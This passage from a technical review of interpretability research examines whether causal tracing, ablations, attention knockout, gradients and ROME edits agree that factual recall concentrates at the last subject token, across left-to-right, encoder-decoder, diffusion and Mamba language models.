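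This is good evidence that noise disrupts attention heads in that task, but it doesn't explain the direction of the result for facts. Restoring a group of heads in the John and Mary task recovered less under noise than under replacement, whereas restoring MLP outputs for facts recovered more. Unlike with facts, when GPT-J did addition and subtraction, replacing the numbers gave a sharper MLP peak than noise, by a factor of up to four. For multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same result. Putting the model in an unfamiliar state may make a trace less reliable without consistently raising or lowering its peaks.

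Zhang and Nanda warn that noise might produce illusory or overly inflated results, but they don't claim that it has. They recommend token replacement whenever possible and noise when no suitable partner exists. Suitable partners are hard to find for names, because a partner needs the same number of tokens, a similar meaning and a different answer. This is one reason their comparison has 145 pairs, while the original trace has 1,000 facts.

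Using weaker noise doesn't avoid the problem. When Meng and colleagues reduced the noise to a third of their usual level, so that its standard deviation matched that of the embeddings, it did so little damage that the effects of restoring states were hard to measure.

### Different prompts, different peaks

Averages over many facts show little about how stable the pattern is from one prompt to the next. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied causal tracing to grammar as well as facts, as part of a broader challenge to the idea that MLP layers store knowledge in a form that researchers can locate and edit. They took sentences from a collection of minimal pairs, each a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence that differ in a single respect, such as "those horses" and "that horses". They corrupted the words that determine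 the correct form, then restored hidden states at every token and layer.

On these prompts, Niu and colleagues could no longer distinguish the early site from the late site. This is unsurprising for grammar. In "Carl cures those", the word "those" calls for a plural noun and is also the last prompt token, so the two sites would share a position. Even when other words separate a plural noun from its verb, a model doesn't have to look up anything about the noun to choose "are" over "is". The hypothesis about middle-layer MLPs was about facts, so a different pattern for grammar doesn't contradict it.

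Niu and colleagues' other observation is more troublesome. They report that many factual traces also lack a clear separation between the sites, as do averaged effects, and they take this to mean that the division of labour between MLP and attention layers is unstable. They don't state in their main text how many facts behave this way, so the observation is hard to weigh against the average over 1,000 facts. Any dataset that mixes recalled facts with guesses should contain some such cases, because Saynova and colleagues found a clear peak at the last subject token only for well-known facts.

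Even the same fact can give different peaks. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, describe a graphical tool for tracing and editing facts, and as a demonstration they reworded prompts for GPT-2 XL. The traced layer moved by up to eight layers:

| Prompt | Answer | Traced layer |
|---|---|---|
| "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" | Paris | 16 |
| "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" | Paris | 12 |
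| "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" | Paris | 20 |
| "The Space Needle is located in downtown" | Seattle | 18 |
| "You can find the Space Needle in downtown" | Seattle | 14 |

Two of the Eiffel Tower prompts begin with "The Eiffel Tower", so the clean hidden states and MLP outputs at "Tower" are identical in both. Yet the largest effect is at layer 16 for one prompt and layer 20 for the other. Unless random noise caused this difference, it must come from the words after the name and how the model uses information from the name when processing them. The layer with the largest effect therefore can't simply be the layer at which the model recalls where the Eiffel Tower is, since that layer would be the same in both prompts.

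However, random noise could plausibly explain why the peak layer differs between wordings. Benz and colleagues report one layer for each wording, without the height or width of the peak. If the effect is nearly as large at layer 16 as at layer 20, a new draw of noise could change which layer has the larger effect. Repeating the trace of a single prompt many times would show how much the peak moves when the wording stays fixed. The demonstration covers only five prompts about two landmarks, so it gives a reason not to rely on the peak of one trace, but no estimate of how often or how far the peak moves.

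### Which measurements test the position

Much of this evidence can't show whether the last subject token is special, because the experimenters intervened only at that token. This is true of Zhang and Nanda's comparisons of noise with replacement and of joint windows with single layers, the severing test in GPT-J, and the test in which Choe and colleagues set outputs to zero. These experiments test which layers and which component matter at the last subject token, but they would not have detected an even larger effect at "Space". The figures in *KnowledgeDebugger* concern only the layer.

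The maps of restored states and outputs cover every position. In Choe and colleagues' maps, the early effects appeared at the last subject token in the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, although attention's share of these effects varied. So the finding about position held up across model families better than the claim that MLP layers dominate. But the earlier name tokens are at a disadvantage in all of these maps.

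Zhang and Nanda also ran one experiment at all positions, restoring windows of five MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL. They added up the effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided the result by the corresponding sum for the middle subject tokens:

| Corruption | Scored by probability | Scored by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

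A value above 1 means that the last subject token had a larger effect than the middle tokens. With probability, as in the original experiments, its effect was clearly larger. With the logit difference, its effect was only slightly larger under replacement, and the middle tokens had the larger effect under noise. In GPT-J, too, probability favoured the last subject token more than the logit difference did.

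An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 1.8% in the corrupted run. Restoring a middle name token raises its logit by 2, restoring the last one raises it by 4, and all other logits stay the same. The probability rises to about 12% with the middle token and 50% with the last. The second logit gain is twice the first, but the second probability gain is nearly five times the first (48 points against 10). If the answer had started at 12%, the same logit gains would have raised it to 50% and 88%, and the second probability gain would also have been twice the first. Probability therefore exaggerates the larger effect most when the corruption leaves the answer's probability close to zero. Token replacement is more likely to do this than noise, because it can make a different answer highly probable. This would fit the larger gap between the two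 scores in the first row of the table.

Probability measures what the model would output, so a reader who wants to know which state brings "Paris" back may reasonably prefer it. But it can hide harmful effects. If the corrupted run gives Paris a probability of 3%, no restoration can reduce it by more than three percentage points, whereas a logit can keep falling. Negative effects like those before the last subject token in GPT-NeoX would then be hard to see. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference for this reason, and because it ignores components that make all cities more likely. However, the logit difference depends on which wrong answer is chosen for comparison, and that choice is arbitrary when the corruption is noise.

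The value of 0.77 doesn't show that the middle-layer peak occurs at the middle subject tokens, because the sums include the first few layers. Restoring MLP outputs in those layers can have a large effect at any name token because of the first MLP layer's influence in GPT-2. Restoring "Space" there may do little more than give the model back a clean word, which attention can still carry to "le". Computing the same ratio for layers 10 to 25 alone would show whether the last subject token's advantage in the middle layers also depends on the score.

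## What happens in models that read in both directions

In a GPT-style model, the earlier name tokens can't attend to later ones, so restoring one of them never supplies the whole name. If the last subject token stands out only for this reason, its advantage should vanish in a model where every token can attend to every other, and the peak should spread across the name or move to a different token. Researchers have applied causal tracing to two kinds of model that allow this test. Encoder-decoder models process the whole prompt in both directions before generating an answer from left to right. Masked diffusion models fill in missing tokens step by step, using the text on both sides of each gap.

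Bidirectional attention makes the four name tokens more equal in what they can attend to. The state at "The" can take in "Space", "Need" and "le" within the first layer. It also now picks up noise from those tokens, even when the embedding at "The" has been restored. If effects still concentrate at one end of the name, the cause must be the text, the training or some other part of the architecture.

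In a bidirectional model, noise can also return to a restored state through later tokens. The tokens "is", "in" and "downtown" pick up noise from the name and can pass it back to "le". Restoring "le" may therefore recover less of the answer even if the clean state holds the same information, which makes the height of a peak harder to interpret than its position.

If the peak stayed at the last subject token in a model that reads in both directions, that would show that the attention rule isn't necessary for the peak, though the rule could still contribute to it in GPT-2 XL.

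### Encoder-decoder models

In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues traced facts in English and ten other languages. One of their models was mT5, an encoder-decoder model with 3.7 billion parameters. Its encoder reads the prompt, in which a placeholder marks the missing object, and its decoder writes the object. Every decoder layer can read the encoder's output through cross-attention. The researchers added the usual Gaussian noise to the subject and restored MLP or attention outputs in windows of three layers.

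The MLP layers in mT5's encoder had a strong effect at the last subject token and only a slightly weaker one at the first. This is close to what we would expect if the attention rule causes the peak, because the first token in this encoder can read the tokens after it.

The effect also extended across all the encoder layers, rather than fading after the early or middle ones. The architecture can explain this, since the decoder reads the encoder's final output, so information can stay at the name until the last encoder layer and still reach the answer. When Fierro and colleagues blocked the decoder from reading the subject tokens, blocking the later decoder layers impaired the answer most, so the decoder still uses the name's states at that stage.

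mT5 differs from GPT-2 XL in much more than the direction of attention. It has a separate decoder, it was trained to fill in missing stretches of text, and it was given different prompts. Fierro and colleagues used all their sentence templates for mT5, but for left-to-right models they could use only those that end with the object.

They also based their main conclusions on the answer's logit because they found, like Zhang and Nanda, that probability overstates the effect of some tokens relative to others. Using logits could by itself narrow the gap between the first and last tokens, but they scored their left-to-right models the same way and describe a strong effect at the first token only for mT5.

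Of those left-to-right models, EuroLLM (9 billion parameters) has an early site in the MLP layers at the last subject token, but XGLM (7.5 billion) has none in either its MLP or its attention layers, even in English, where it completed 1,812 facts correctly. Left-to-right attention is therefore not enough to produce an early MLP site. The trace of XGLM used windows of only four layers, so it could have missed a site made up of many small contributions, although five-layer windows revealed a site in EuroLLM.

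Another trace of an encoder-decoder model doesn't answer the question. In *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, Farahani and Johansson (2024) studied ATLAS, which looks up a passage before it answers. They gave it passages with a false answer, such as one that made Milan the capital of Sweden, and added noise to the subject's name in the passage. They measured which restored states made the model more likely to copy the false answer.

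They report separate averages for the first, middle and last subject tokens but discuss the subject tokens only as a group. The subject still appeared without noise in the question. A strong effect at "Sweden" would show that the word helps the model judge whether the passage is relevant, which is different from recalling a capital from its weights.

### Matched pairs of models

A better comparison would change the direction of attention and keep everything else as similar as possible. Park and Jo tried this in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, with two main pairs of models. Each pair matches a left-to-right model with a masked diffusion model that has the same number of layers and about the same number of parameters.

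The first pair is LLaMA-3 8B and LLaDA 8B, a diffusion model trained from scratch. The second is Qwen2.5 7B and Dream 7B, which started from Qwen2.5's weights and then learned to fill in masked text. The second pair is the more closely controlled comparison, but Dream, unlike LLaDA, may have kept patterns that Qwen2.5 learned under left-to-right attention.

A masked diffusion model is trained on text in which a random share of the tokens has been replaced by a mask token, and it learns to predict the missing ones. To trace such a model, Park and Jo added eight mask tokens after the prompt and measured the answer's probability at the first one. They started with 1,209 facts from Meng and colleagues' work and, for each model, kept those it completed correctly. They used the same noise level as in the GPT-2 XL study and, like Saynova and colleagues, measured each effect as a share of the damage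 the noise had done.

All four models had an early site at the last subject token, mainly in the MLP layers. Qwen2.5 and Dream also showed an effect of early attention there, consistent with Choe and colleagues' traces of Qwen models. The early site was weaker and more diffuse in LLaDA and Dream, however.

A difference in confidence could have caused this, because effects tend to be larger for facts that a model is sure of. LLaMA-3 gave the right answers an average probability of 71%, compared with 54% for LLaDA. Park and Jo therefore sorted the facts into nine ranges by their probability in the clean run and compared the models within each range. Four of the nine show the pattern:

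| Probability in the clean run | LLaMA-3 | LLaDA | Qwen2.5 | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20% | 71% | 21% | 84% | 34% |
| 40–50% | 78% | 14% | 77% | 35% |
| 70–80% | 68% | 20% | 74% | 46% |
| 90–100% | 86% | 49% | 93% | 67% |

Across all nine ranges, LLaDA's peak recovery at the last subject token was 18 to 57% as high as LLaMA-3's, and Dream's was 41 to 72% as high as Qwen2.5's. Confidence therefore doesn't explain the gap. The models in a pair may have completed different facts, since each had its own set of correct answers, but that alone is unlikely to have produced such a large difference in every range.

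Park and Jo conclude that recall in diffusion models happens in the same place but is spread over more layers and positions. The lower, broader peak is consistent with this. If LLaDA's later layers collect information from all the name tokens, restoring one token would recover only part of that information. But noise returning from the words after the name could also lower the peak, even if LLaDA relied on the last token as much as LLaMA-3 does. Comparing peak heights at the first, middle and last subject tokens would help separate these explanations, but the paper gives exact heights only for the last.

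The type of corruption may matter too. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traces LLaDA with mask tokens instead of Gaussian noise, because diffusion models already process partly masked text in training and generation. It finds that attention in the first layer assembles a state that the early MLP layers then read, and reports the same for Dream. This resembles the attention and MLP steps that combine the pieces of a word in left-to-right models. Tracing the same facts with both kinds of corruption would show how much of LLaDA's weaker peak is due to the noise.

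### Three more pairs

Park and Jo repeated the trace on three more pairs. LLaDA-1.5 is LLaDA with additional training, so it adds little independent evidence. Developers made DiffuLLaMA and DiffuGPT-m by adapting the weights of LLaMA-2 7B and GPT-2 Medium to masked diffusion.

The early site was at the last subject token in LLaDA-1.5, DiffuLLaMA and all three left-to-right models, but at the first subject token in DiffuGPT-m. DiffuGPT-m inherited its weights from a model whose peak was at the last subject token, so the peak moved when the attention rule was removed, as the test predicts.

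DiffuGPT-m is by far the smallest of the diffusion models, with 355 million parameters, and its size may have contributed to the result. The first position in a text may also matter, since Geva and colleagues saw that it plays a special role in GPT-2 XL. If GPT-2 Medium treats that position similarly and DiffuGPT-m inherited this behavior, the first token of the name would have an extra effect in prompts that begin with the subject.

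The peak stayed at the last subject token in four of the five diffusion models, so the attention rule can't be the only cause. LLaDA provides the strongest support, because the other three are either a variant of LLaDA or derived from left-to-right models. The rule may still contribute, which would fit the weaker peaks, the mT5 result and the exception in DiffuGPT-m, but none of these comparisons measures how much. LLaDA and LLaMA-3 also differ in training data and task, and either difference could affect the height of the peak.

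### Gradients, knockouts and edits in diffusion models

Since noise can return to a restored state, it helps to have evidence that doesn't depend on restoring anything. Park and Jo calculated how sensitive the answer in LLaDA and Dream is to each MLP output when the prompt is clean. For the output m at one token and layer, the score is

attribution = Σₕ mₕ × ∂ log P(answer) / ∂mₕ

where the sum runs over the entries of the vector. Each derivative measures how much the log probability would change with a tiny change in that entry. If the model behaved linearly, the sum would be the drop in log probability from removing the whole output. They averaged the absolute values over facts, so outputs that favour the answer and outputs that work against it both count as important.

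This score was highest at the last subject token. The result matters for position because the score covers every token and doesn't involve adding noise to the name tokens. However, a transformer isn't linear, so the score can be a poor guide to the effect of actually removing an output.

In a separate experiment, Park and Jo set the MLP outputs to zero in ten neighbouring layers, but only at the last subject token. The experiment therefore shows which layers matter at that token, not whether the token matters more than others. The layers that mattered were much the same as in the trace. The rank correlation with tracing was 0.95 for LLaDA and 0.98 for Dream, and for the gradient scores it was 0.90 and 0.98.

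These correlations support the general location in the early to middle layers, but not a precise match. Neighbouring ten-layer windows share nine layers, so each curve is smooth, and any two smooth curves that are high in the early layers and then decline will have a high rank correlation.

The last set of experiments changed the models' weights. Park and Jo used the method from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, which first finds a vector that would make the model give a new answer if it appeared at a chosen token. It then adjusts several MLP layers so that they produce this vector when the model reads the name. In LLaDA and Dream, edits worked best at the last subject token, remained strong at the first, and became much less effective after the name. The three additional diffusion models gave these success rates:

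| Model | First subject token | Last subject token | First token after the subject | First answer position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-1.5 | 68% | 95% | 41% | 52% |
| DiffuLLaMA | 65% | 96% | 33% | 0% |
| DiffuGPT-m | 62% | 91% | 65% | 25% |

Edits in LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5, which can't read ahead, followed the same trend, so reading ahead isn't needed to explain why edits at the first token succeed. The comparison in the table is also biased towards the last token, because Park and Jo chose the layers for each model by testing edits at that token and then used the same layers at the other positions. Edits at the first token might have worked better in different layers.

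In DiffuGPT-m, the trace peaked at the first token, but edits succeeded far more often at the last. Park and Jo therefore don't treat the exact peak as the best place to edit. Likewise, the success of edits at the last token in LLaDA is weak evidence that LLaDA normally recalls facts there.

In LLaDA, 92% of the edits succeeded when the new answer had one token, but only 27% did when it had four. LLaMA-3's success rate fell only from 98% to 89%. The method had prepared each edit for a fully masked answer, and many edits failed once LLaDA had filled in part of it. Preparing them for partly filled answers as well raised LLaDA's success rate with four tokens to 73%. The traces cover only single-token answers, read from a fully masked block in one pass, so they can't show whether the last subject token stays as important while a diffusion model fills in a longer answer.

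### Left-to-right reading without attention

Mamba is a family of language models that process text left to right without attention, whereas diffusion models keep attention and drop the left-to-right order. Each Mamba layer carries a running summary of the text from one token to the next, so a hidden state depends only on the current token and earlier ones. A gate controls how much of this information passes through, and the model has no separate MLP layers.

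In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) traced 400 facts in the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Mamba. They replaced tokens, such as swapping Michael Jordan for Pelé in a prompt about his sport, so the results don't depend on Gaussian noise. The early site again appeared at the last subject token, in the early to middle layers, and the late site at the last prompt token. Since Mamba has no attention or separate MLP layers, the early site doesn't require either.

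The components had less distinct roles than in GPT-2 XL. The part of the layer that carries information between tokens had strong effects only at the late site, like attention in GPT-style models, but no part had strong effects only at the early site. When Sen Sharma and colleagues froze any of the three parts they examined in a severing test, the early states at the last subject token lost much of their effect.

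Sen Sharma and colleagues also blocked what individual tokens pass on to later ones, by replacing it with an average value. Blocking all the subject tokens did the most damage in the early layers, where Mamba presumably needs to combine the parts of the name, and in layers 43 to 48, where it appears to send information about the subject towards the answer. Blocking only the last subject token did less damage in the very early layers, because later layers could compensate, but had a clear effect around layers 20 and 21. They suggest that the model relies on having recognised the full name by then. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) also finds, in both Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, that the answer's probability drops when information from the subject can't reach the last prompt token in late-intermediate layers.

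Sen Sharma and colleagues speculate that predicting text from beginning to end produces this pattern whatever the architecture, because recognising the subject becomes both possible and useful at the end of the name. They expect other left-to-right models to behave similarly. XGLM is difficult to square with this prediction because its MLP and attention layers have no early site. The explanation is also incomplete, because in LLaDA every token has access to the whole name and the peak still appears at the last subject token.

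### Why the last token might still stand out

LLaDA's training gives no obvious reason to favour the end of a name, because each token is equally likely to be masked wherever it appears. But sentences and names are not symmetrical, and a model could learn a preference from them. LLaDA's results rule out inherited weights as a full explanation. None of these studies directly tests the other possible reasons.

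One possible reason is that the last token is often the most informative about the subject. Many people share a first name, and in English the surname usually comes last, so a bidirectional model might build its representation of a person around the surname. But Sen Sharma and colleagues point out that in "Eiffel Tower", the pieces of "Eiffel" are more informative than "Tower". If informativeness explains the preference for the last token, the peak in LLaDA should move towards the beginning for names like this one.

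Closeness to the rest of the sentence could also matter. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", the last subject token is nearest to the relation and the answer. If the model tends to read from nearby tokens, it would learn to keep information about the subject in that token. The traces of LLaDA and Dream can't distinguish this explanation from others, because the masked answer always came after the prompt.

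The multilingual results don't settle the question either. Fierro and colleagues found consistent patterns across languages with different word orders, but even in languages where the verb normally comes last, such as Turkish and Korean, the subject still tends to precede the object and the verb. Their mT5 prompts did include templates with the object before the end. If closeness matters, mixing these with ordinary templates would make the first and last tokens look more alike on average, which is what they observed. The near tie in mT5 could therefore come from the prompts as well as from the encoder's ability to read ahead.

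A bidirectional model can fill in a blank that comes before the subject, which allows a direct test of whether the effect peaks at the last subject token because that token is closest to the relation and the answer. In a prompt like "Downtown [blank] is home to the Space Needle", the beginning of the name is closer to both. If closeness is the cause, the peak should move from "le" towards "The" or "Space".

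## Whether ablations, blocked attention, gradients and edits pick the same token

Causal tracing restores clean states in a run with a damaged subject. Researchers have also removed states from clean runs, blocked attention between tokens, calculated gradients and edited weights. If these methods also single out the last subject token, the early site is less likely to be an artefact of restoration. However, they test different things. For "le" in "The Space Needle is in downtown", they compare as follows:

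| Method | What the experimenter does | What a strong effect at "le" means |
|---|---|---|
| Restoration | Puts the clean state at "le" into a corrupted run | The state is enough to bring back part of the answer |
| Ablation | Removes a state or output at "le" from a clean run | The rest of the network can't fully make up for the loss |
| Attention knockout | Stops "downtown" from reading "le" | The answer depends on information that passes directly between them |
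| Gradient | Calculates the effect of tiny changes at "le" | The answer is sensitive to small changes in the state |
| Edit | Changes an MLP layer so that it writes a new vector at "le" | Later layers can turn a suitable vector there into a new answer |

Ablations, blocked attention, gradients and edits normally start from a clean prompt, so noise in the rest of the name doesn't put the earlier tokens at a disadvantage. But the causal attention mask still prevents the state at "Space" from containing the whole name.

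### Ablations

An ablation tests whether the model needs a state, and how the tokens rank can depend on the layer. In the invented network with two name tokens, corrupting the first token's embedding did more damage than corrupting the last token's, but after layer 1, corrupting the last token did more. To rank the tokens of a real name, an experimenter would therefore have to ablate each one separately at many layers.

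The main ablation studies of left-to-right transformers don't compare subject tokens with each other. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal et al. (2023) set the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers in GPT-J to zero, but at all the subject tokens at once. Choe et al. and Geva et al. removed outputs only at the last subject token. These experiments show which layers and components matter, but can't show whether "le" matters more than "Space" in "Space Needle".

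### Blocked attention

Attention knockout removes a connection between two tokens. In each attention head, the weight that token i gives to token j is

weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(score(i, k))

Geva and colleagues set score(i, j) to minus infinity in every head of the chosen layers. This makes the attention weight zero, and the remaining weights grow so they still add up to one. They blocked the last prompt token from attending to the subject in nine consecutive layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, and measured the change in the answer's probability.

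The probability fell most, by up to 60%, when the blocked layers were in the middle to upper part of the network. Blocking the words outside the subject reduced the probability most in earlier layers, by 35% to 45%. The subject's information reached the end of the prompt in the same range of layers whether or not the subject came first.

In GPT-2 XL, the traced effect at the last subject token peaks earlier, at layer 15. This is consistent with the knockout result, because restoring that token's hidden state works best before later tokens have attended to it, while knockout shows when the last prompt token attends to it.

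Blocking attention to the whole subject can't show which of its tokens matters most. The follow-up test in GPT-2 XL let the last prompt token read only one subject token, and the last subject token clearly mattered most. When the last prompt token could read only one of the other subject tokens, the probability fell by up to 100%. That is surprising, since blocking every subject token reduced it by at most 60% on average. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the larger drops may be for individual facts.

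In this test, the last prompt token could still read the words between the subject and itself, such as "is" and "in". The mask prevents "The" and "Space" from replacing "le", but "is" and "in" can both hold information about the full name. Since they usually didn't make up for the loss of "le", the model must have learned to read much of the subject's information directly from the end of the name.

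Geva and colleagues also measured how often the right answer was the top token in the output of at least one attention layer at the end of the prompt:

| Tokens that the last prompt token can't read | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| The last subject token | 37.7% | 41.1% |
| All subject tokens | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| All except the last subject token and itself | 44.4% | 34.8% |

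Blocking the last subject token alone caused a drop about 80% as large as blocking the whole subject did in GPT-2 XL, and about 73% as large in GPT-J. The earlier tokens don't necessarily account for the remaining 20% or 27%, because the effects may overlap and the table has no row for blocking only those tokens.

The last row shows that the last subject token isn't sufficient for every fact. In both models, the rate was well below normal when the last prompt token could attend only to itself and the last subject token. Some of this loss comes from blocking attention to the relation, and some may come from blocking attention to the first position in the text, which matters in these models whatever word is there.

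Knockout can also miss information that has already moved through another token. If "is" attends to the subject in an early layer, blocking attention from "downtown" to "le" in later layers won't remove the subject information already at "is". Geva and colleagues blocked attention in several layers at once to reduce this problem. Varying the number of blocked layers from 1 to 21 didn't change the overall pattern, except that blocking attention to the relation in a single layer of GPT-2 XL had no significant effect.

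### Gradients

A gradient can be misleading when a large change has a different effect from a tiny one. Integrated gradients address the problem by averaging over a path from a baseline, often a vector of zeros, to the actual value. For entry n of a vector h with baseline b, the score is

IGₙ = (hₙ − bₙ) × average of ∂F/∂hₙ along the path from b to h

where F is the model's output for the answer. The scores of all the entries add up to the total change in F between the baseline and the actual vector.

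Meng and colleagues calculated integrated gradients for hidden states, MLP outputs and attention outputs, using 50 steps along each path. They did this for five prompts in which causal tracing had shown a decisive effect at the last subject token. The maps were scattered, with no clear concentration at that token or in the middle MLP layers. Meng and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients respond strongly to local features and reveal less about how recall is organised on a large scale.

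A disagreement like this doesn't have to mean that one of the methods is wrong. Suppose two redundant lookups, x and y, each equal 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run, and together contribute

0.6 × min(1, x + y)

to the answer's score. In the clean run, the contribution is already at its maximum, so a small change in x does nothing and the gradient is zero. Integrated gradients also give zero, because y stays at 1 while x moves from 0 to 1. But in the corrupted run, where y is 0, restoring x gains the full 0.6.

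Subject tracing adds no noise to the embedding of "downtown", so restoring that embedding has exactly zero effect. The gradient there can still be large, because changing the word could change the answer. Some of the scatter in a gradient map may therefore come from parts of the prompt that affect the answer but that subject tracing can't detect.

Meng and colleagues plotted the norm, or length, of each vector, which may have added to the scatter because the norm ignores the signs of the entries. A vector with entries of 3 and −3 has no net effect on the answer, but its norm is about 4.2. A state whose contributions cancel out could therefore look important.

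Geva and colleagues also used norms, but they multiplied each state by its gradient in the clean run instead of following a path. On average across their prompts, the subject tokens stayed relevant until about two-thirds of the way through GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, while the relation mattered mostly in the first few layers. This fits the knockout results, but Geva and colleagues describe the subject tokens as a group, so it is weak evidence about which one matters most.

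The gradient score for LLaDA and Dream in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* agreed with tracing on the last subject token. It kept the signs when summing each vector's entries and averaged over many facts. Either choice, or the difference in models, could explain why its result was clearer than the five maps for GPT-2 XL. Calculating the same score for GPT-2 XL would help separate these explanations.

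### Edits at different tokens

Meng and colleagues tested their account of recall by changing the model's weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second matrix of an MLP layer as a memory that turns a key into a value. The key k is the long vector inside the MLP layer at a chosen token, and the value v is the layer's output there. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME looks for a value that produces "Paris" and then changes the matrix W so that the key for the Space Needle gives this value:

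W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying W_new by k gives exactly v. The matrix C summarises keys from 100,000 tokens sampled from Wikipedia, which helps keep the edit from disturbing other associations.

Meng and colleagues edited facts in GPT-2 XL at each combination of layer and token group. They checked whether the new answer became more probable than the old one, whether it carried over to rephrased prompts, and whether similar subjects kept their original answers. Edits worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers, and carried over best to rephrased prompts at layer 18. Edits at earlier or later tokens carried over poorly, changed the answers for other subjects, or both.

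The match with causal tracing is good on average, but the design of the edit also favours the end of the name. At later tokens such as "is" or "downtown", the key depends on the words after the subject. A rephrased prompt may therefore produce a different key and fail to trigger the edit, while a prompt about another landmark may produce a similar key and trigger it by mistake. At "le", the last subject token, the key can represent the full name but can't depend on the words that follow.

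At "Space", the key can't reflect "Needle", so the edit would affect prompts about the Space Shuttle too. The edit would probably also come too late, because by the middle layers "le" has probably read most of what it needs from "Space". The knockout results suggest that the last prompt token seldom needs to read "Space" directly, so an edit there may have little effect on the answer, even if the original state at "Space" was essential for recognising the name.

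*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* likewise attributes the convention of editing the last subject token to left-to-right attention. In LLaDA, where every token can attend to the whole prompt, editing the last subject token still worked best, but edits at the first also succeeded at least 97.5% of the time. This fits the explanation, but edits at the first token also worked fairly well in LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5, where tokens can't attend to later ones. The edited prompt always contains the right name, so an edit can succeed on that prompt even if its key would also match other names.

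ROME can also fail for a numerical reason unrelated to recall. Benz and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to place China in Antarctica, using a prompt that began with "China". Earlier work had identified single-token subjects in the first position as dangerous. After the edit, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose fifty-fold. The denominator in the update formula and the size of the update were both outside their normal range by a factor of about a thousand.

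Edits to "Sri Lanka" at the start of a prompt and to "Germany" in the middle of one did not cause this damage. A corrected version of ROME also avoided the collapse for "China". Since many prompts begin with the subject, the same problem could have lowered the first subject token's scores in the original sweep.

### What a successful edit shows

To change the Space Needle's location from Seattle to Paris, ROME searches for any vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when used as the MLP output at the chosen token. It also penalises changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", to preserve the model's understanding of what the Space Needle is. It doesn't look for where the model stores "Seattle". A successful edit therefore shows that later tokens can read from the chosen token's position and that a suitable vector there can change the answer.

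An edit at the last subject token could succeed even if the MLP layers there had never stored the original fact. Suppose "le" normally passes on only the identity of the Space Needle, and an MLP layer at "downtown", the end of the prompt, retrieves Seattle. An edit could still write a vector at "le" that attention carries to "downtown", where it favours Paris.

Causal tracing leaves the same ambiguity, but it at least restores a vector that the model computed itself.

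Edited answers also seem to arise differently from original ones. Benz and colleagues edited layer 17 of GPT-2 XL to change Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany, and converted the hidden state after each layer into a ranking of tokens. Before the edit, "South" reached the top of the ranking at layer 42, but after it, "Germany" was already at the top at layer 24. This is a single example, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the edit only replaced one stored birthplace with another.

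*Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) compared ROME edits with facts the model had already learned. Averaged over 50 experiments, the edited answers had a probability above 99%, compared with about 60% for the original facts. The original facts' probabilities were more stable during further training. ROME's high confidence is partly by design, since it usually keeps adjusting the new vector until the answer's probability reaches at least about 95% or it hits a limit of 20 steps. But the difference in stability is another reason not to assume that the model stores its own facts the way it stores edited ones.

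### Traced layers and edited layers

If edits worked because they changed the place where a fact was stored, an edit should be more successful where the trace for that fact is stronger. Hase and colleagues tested this for layers, using 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. They edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers and measured success as

rewrite score = [P(new answer, after) − P(new answer, before)] / [1 − P(new answer, before)]

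A score of 1 means the edit made the new answer certain. For each fact and layer, they also restored five neighbouring MLP outputs at a time and took the largest traced effect at any token.

The choice of edited layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the traced effect raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, which ROME normally edits in GPT-J, stronger traced effects were associated with slightly less successful edits (correlation −0.13). For many facts, the trace peaked outside layers 4 to 9, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but editing within layers 4 to 9 still worked.

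These percentages partly reflect how easy the edits were. The average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing results to explain. Much of the 94.7% may come from the difference between the other layers and the last one, where the MLP output at the last subject token can't affect the answer.

But the finding also held where edits were less uniformly successful. When Hase and colleagues measured success on rephrased prompts, the edited layer explained only 27.9% of the variation for ROME, and tracing added just 2.4 percentage points. They also tested other editing methods and goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and tracing never added more than 3.2 points for the rewrite score. The largest gain came when the edit had to produce the right answer from a noisy subject, as in causal tracing.

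The suggested explanation is that an edit in one layer can override information from others. This makes sense because a strong vector added at layer 5 or layer 20 can still be in the residual stream when attention reads the subject's name, whichever layers supplied the original information.

### From layers to positions

Hase and colleagues didn't compare tokens, so their finding gives no direct reason to doubt that the last subject token is special. They used ROME to edit at that token, and their main analysis kept only the strongest traced effect in each layer, wherever it occurred. Results were similar when they used the effect at the last subject token instead, but the edit position didn't change. They credit causal tracing with helping to reveal the role of MLP layers at that token, and note that ROME works better there on average.

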